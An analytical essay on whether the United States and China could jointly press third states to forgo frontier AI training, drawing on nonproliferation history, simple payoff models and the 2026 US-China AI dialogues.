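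The state accepts a weaker promise because refusing has become worse, not because the offer has improved. Joint denial is therefore a threat, even if a benefit comes with it. At the new minimum, the state ends up with 0.5, when it could previously have had 2.

China would contribute less than half of this pressure today. It has few chips to export, and the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could already deny most states the hardware to train a frontier model. China's cooperation would matter more as Huawei's production grew. Chinese cooperation would also close other routes to frontier AI, such as hiring Chinese engineers, training in Chinese-run data centres abroad, and building on China's increasingly strong open-weight models.

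Fear of the technology could do some of the same work without a threat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, and pausing carries none. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they are less afraid, several outcomes are possible:

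- Both race, most readily when they are almost level.
- Both would rather pause together, but each will do so only if it trusts the other.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The model leaves out third states on the grounds that computing power and talent are so concentrated. But after the United States and China had stopped, a capable third state would be in much the same position as the laggard. Suppose it valued a safe success at 1 and the world as it is at 0, and believed that any success had a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A success would then be worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe, so the state would do better not to race if it thought a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe success was good. That threshold is the same whether its programme has a 5% or a 50% chance of success. A government convinced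 of the danger would therefore need little inducement to stop, while one that thought the risk was 1% would race unless it thought a catastrophe at least 99 times as bad.

Scher and colleagues rely largely on this kind of persuasion, though they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### The nuclear regime as collusion

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar joint request during the Cold War. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime as collusion between the two superpowers, in which each restrained its clients, the states that relied on it for protection, weapons or technology.

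Rivals might agree to this because each can gain only if both act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superpower loses 2 by restraining its own clients, because they resent the restraint and may look for another protector, and gains 3 if the other side's clients are restrained. If both superpowers act, each gains 1. Collusion also protects each from losing a client to the other, since a client that wants a bomb will not get one by changing sides.

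Several events fit this account. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet, and by the end of 1966 the two powers had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also made its Eastern European allies return spent reactor fuel, from which they could have extracted plutonium. In 1985 it persuaded North Korea to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising it reactors.

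These events are weaker evidence of a bargain than they seem, because each superpower had its own reasons to keep its clients non-nuclear. An ally with a bomb can start a war that its protector does not want. Moscow began withholding the bomb from China in 1958, well before the superpowers reached any understanding on the treaty. The method also failed with North Korea, which never received the reactors and later left the treaty and built a bomb.

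### Can it work when one side has few clients?

China has almost no states to restrain, because seven of the twelve that matter most to a limit on frontier AI are American treaty allies and none is among China's closest partners. In the invented numbers, the United States would lose 2 by restraining its allies and get almost nothing in return, while China would gain 3 for almost no effort. Washington would refuse those terms unless China added something worth more than 2.

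China's own restraint could be that addition. The United States would value a verified halt to Chinese frontier training far more than a promise from any Chinese partner. But China would expect an American halt in exchange, so it could hardly also count its own halt as compensation for the United States restraining its allies. China would still owe something for that, and the two powers would have to agree on how much.

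China could contribute by refusing to act as the alternative supplier to the United States. It does not need an alliance with Malaysia or Saudi Arabia to deny them chips for frontier training, or to stop its companies from running that training there. Beijing would lose some sales and goodwill, but it would keep most of its business because it could still sell phone networks, existing models and ordinary cloud services.

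A case from August 1977 suggests that such cooperation can work even when one side has no influence over the state concerned. The Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow had no influence over South Africa's government, but Western countries did, and they pressed it to abandon the test. It complied, then secretly built six bombs over the following years. The two rivals had combined Soviet information with American pressure, but neither offered South Africa anything that removed its reasons for wanting a bomb.

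Collusion between suppliers therefore applies better to AI than collusion between protectors, because it depends on control of chips and data centres, which China partly has, rather than on client states, which it lacks.

### Dividing the offers

Each power could offer what it is best at providing. The United States would strengthen its defence guarantees to allies, and China would offer other states loans, debt relief and a promise of non-interference. The United States would then not have to sign defence treaties with many more states, and China could keep its policy of avoiding alliances.

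Such a division would leave gaps among the states that matter most. Of the five without an American treaty, only Malaysia is an obvious fit for Chinese finance. China has no plausible offer that Taiwan would trust, India restricts Chinese investment, and the two Gulf monarchies do not need loans. Chinese finance also suits the much larger group of poorer states that could host a cluster or let chips pass through but could not build a frontier model. The two powers would have to offer India and the Gulf monarchies both American technology and a say in the rules.

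A promise from China could also matter a lot to America's allies, because some of the harm they fear would come from China. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence battery in 2016, Beijing curbed Chinese tourism to the country and obstructed Korean businesses in China. Beijing could promise not to put this kind of economic pressure on states that forgo frontier AI, an assurance that Washington cannot give Seoul. Similarly, an American promise not to cut off chips or impose new tariffs could matter more to Indonesia or Brazil than another Chinese loan.

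Promises from both powers protect a state more than a single promise only if one can hold when the other fails. Suppose each promise has a 70% chance of holding, the two are independent, and either would be enough for the state. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. But the promises would probably not be independent. If there were also a 20% chance that the agreement between the two powers would collapse and end both promises, the chance would fall to 73%, barely better than the 70% from a single promise.

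The Budapest Memorandum shows how a joint promise can fail. When Russia broke its word to Ukraine, nothing obliged the United States and Britain to take on Russia's commitments. They chose to help, but Ukraine could not have counted on that. Kazakhstan received the same assurances in 1994, and nobody has invaded it. It gave up more than a thousand Soviet warheads, sold the United States about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and received a security assurance from China in 1995. If the United States and China now asked Kazakhstan to forgo frontier AI, its government would remember both Ukraine's experience and its own.

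A better agreement would require each power to deposit its own money and to keep supplying compliant states for a fixed period, perhaps two years, even if the other power withdrew. An open-ended duty would be less believable, because if China resumed frontier training, the United States would probably do the same and would then have little reason to keep paying other states to hold back. Two years of support would at least give those states time to adjust or rebuild.

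### How far the two powers had come by December 2026

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration held its first one with China in September 2026, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The dialogue took place during a round of trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

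On 26 September both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The American version of the announcement calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought such working-level contacts important.

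The two sides seem to want different things from the talks. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a fuller agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, set consequences for failing to report them, and give more countries a say. Both powers would need something like the first three before they could ask other states to accept a limit, and giving more countries a say would help persuade those states to listen.

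It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover AI testing methods and a direct channel for alerts. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but the accounts of their meeting describe no separate session of officials. On 24 November, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

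The leaders agreed on two points in their conversation. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. He told CNBC, in the interview AsiaOne relays, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China.

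Neither point limits training or involves asking anything of third states. A joint request is therefore a long way off, though an incident channel could be a step towards one, because it would let the two governments compare what they knew if a runaway model alarmed them both. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would a joint request be a cartel?

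Critics could call such a request a cartel, because the two dominant suppliers would be agreeing to exclude newcomers while keeping the best existing models for themselves. Calling the nuclear regime "collusion" already implies a similar charge. Hedging states would lose both a chance at frontier AI and the rivalry that leads each power to treat them well. At WAICO's launch, Xi argued that no single country should monopolise AI, and governments that applauded him might object to two countries doing so.

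Defenders of a limit can reply that a cartel cuts supply to profit at its customers' expense. Under the limit, the two largest producers would stop training frontier models too, and a catastrophe would harm people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in causing it. This reply is strong if the danger is real and the two powers accept the same inspections as everyone else, but it fails if they keep training in secret or use the limit to charge other states more for old models.

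The agreement could also include protections that a cartel would not offer. Scher and colleagues propose letting the two powers expand the ruling council, and expect that states with particular leverage over AI may join. A fixed date for reviewing the limit would stop it from becoming permanent by default. Inspectors from Brazil or Indonesia could also join inspections of American and Chinese data centres.

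The clearest test of whether the two powers want safety or are acting as a cartel is how much they pay. In the example, a state's programme was worth 2 to it before the powers began to cooperate, but joint denial lets them buy its restraint with a deal worth 0.5 to it. A cartel would keep the difference, but if the powers wanted to show that safety was their aim, they could offer every state a deal it would have accepted while it could still play one of them off against the other.
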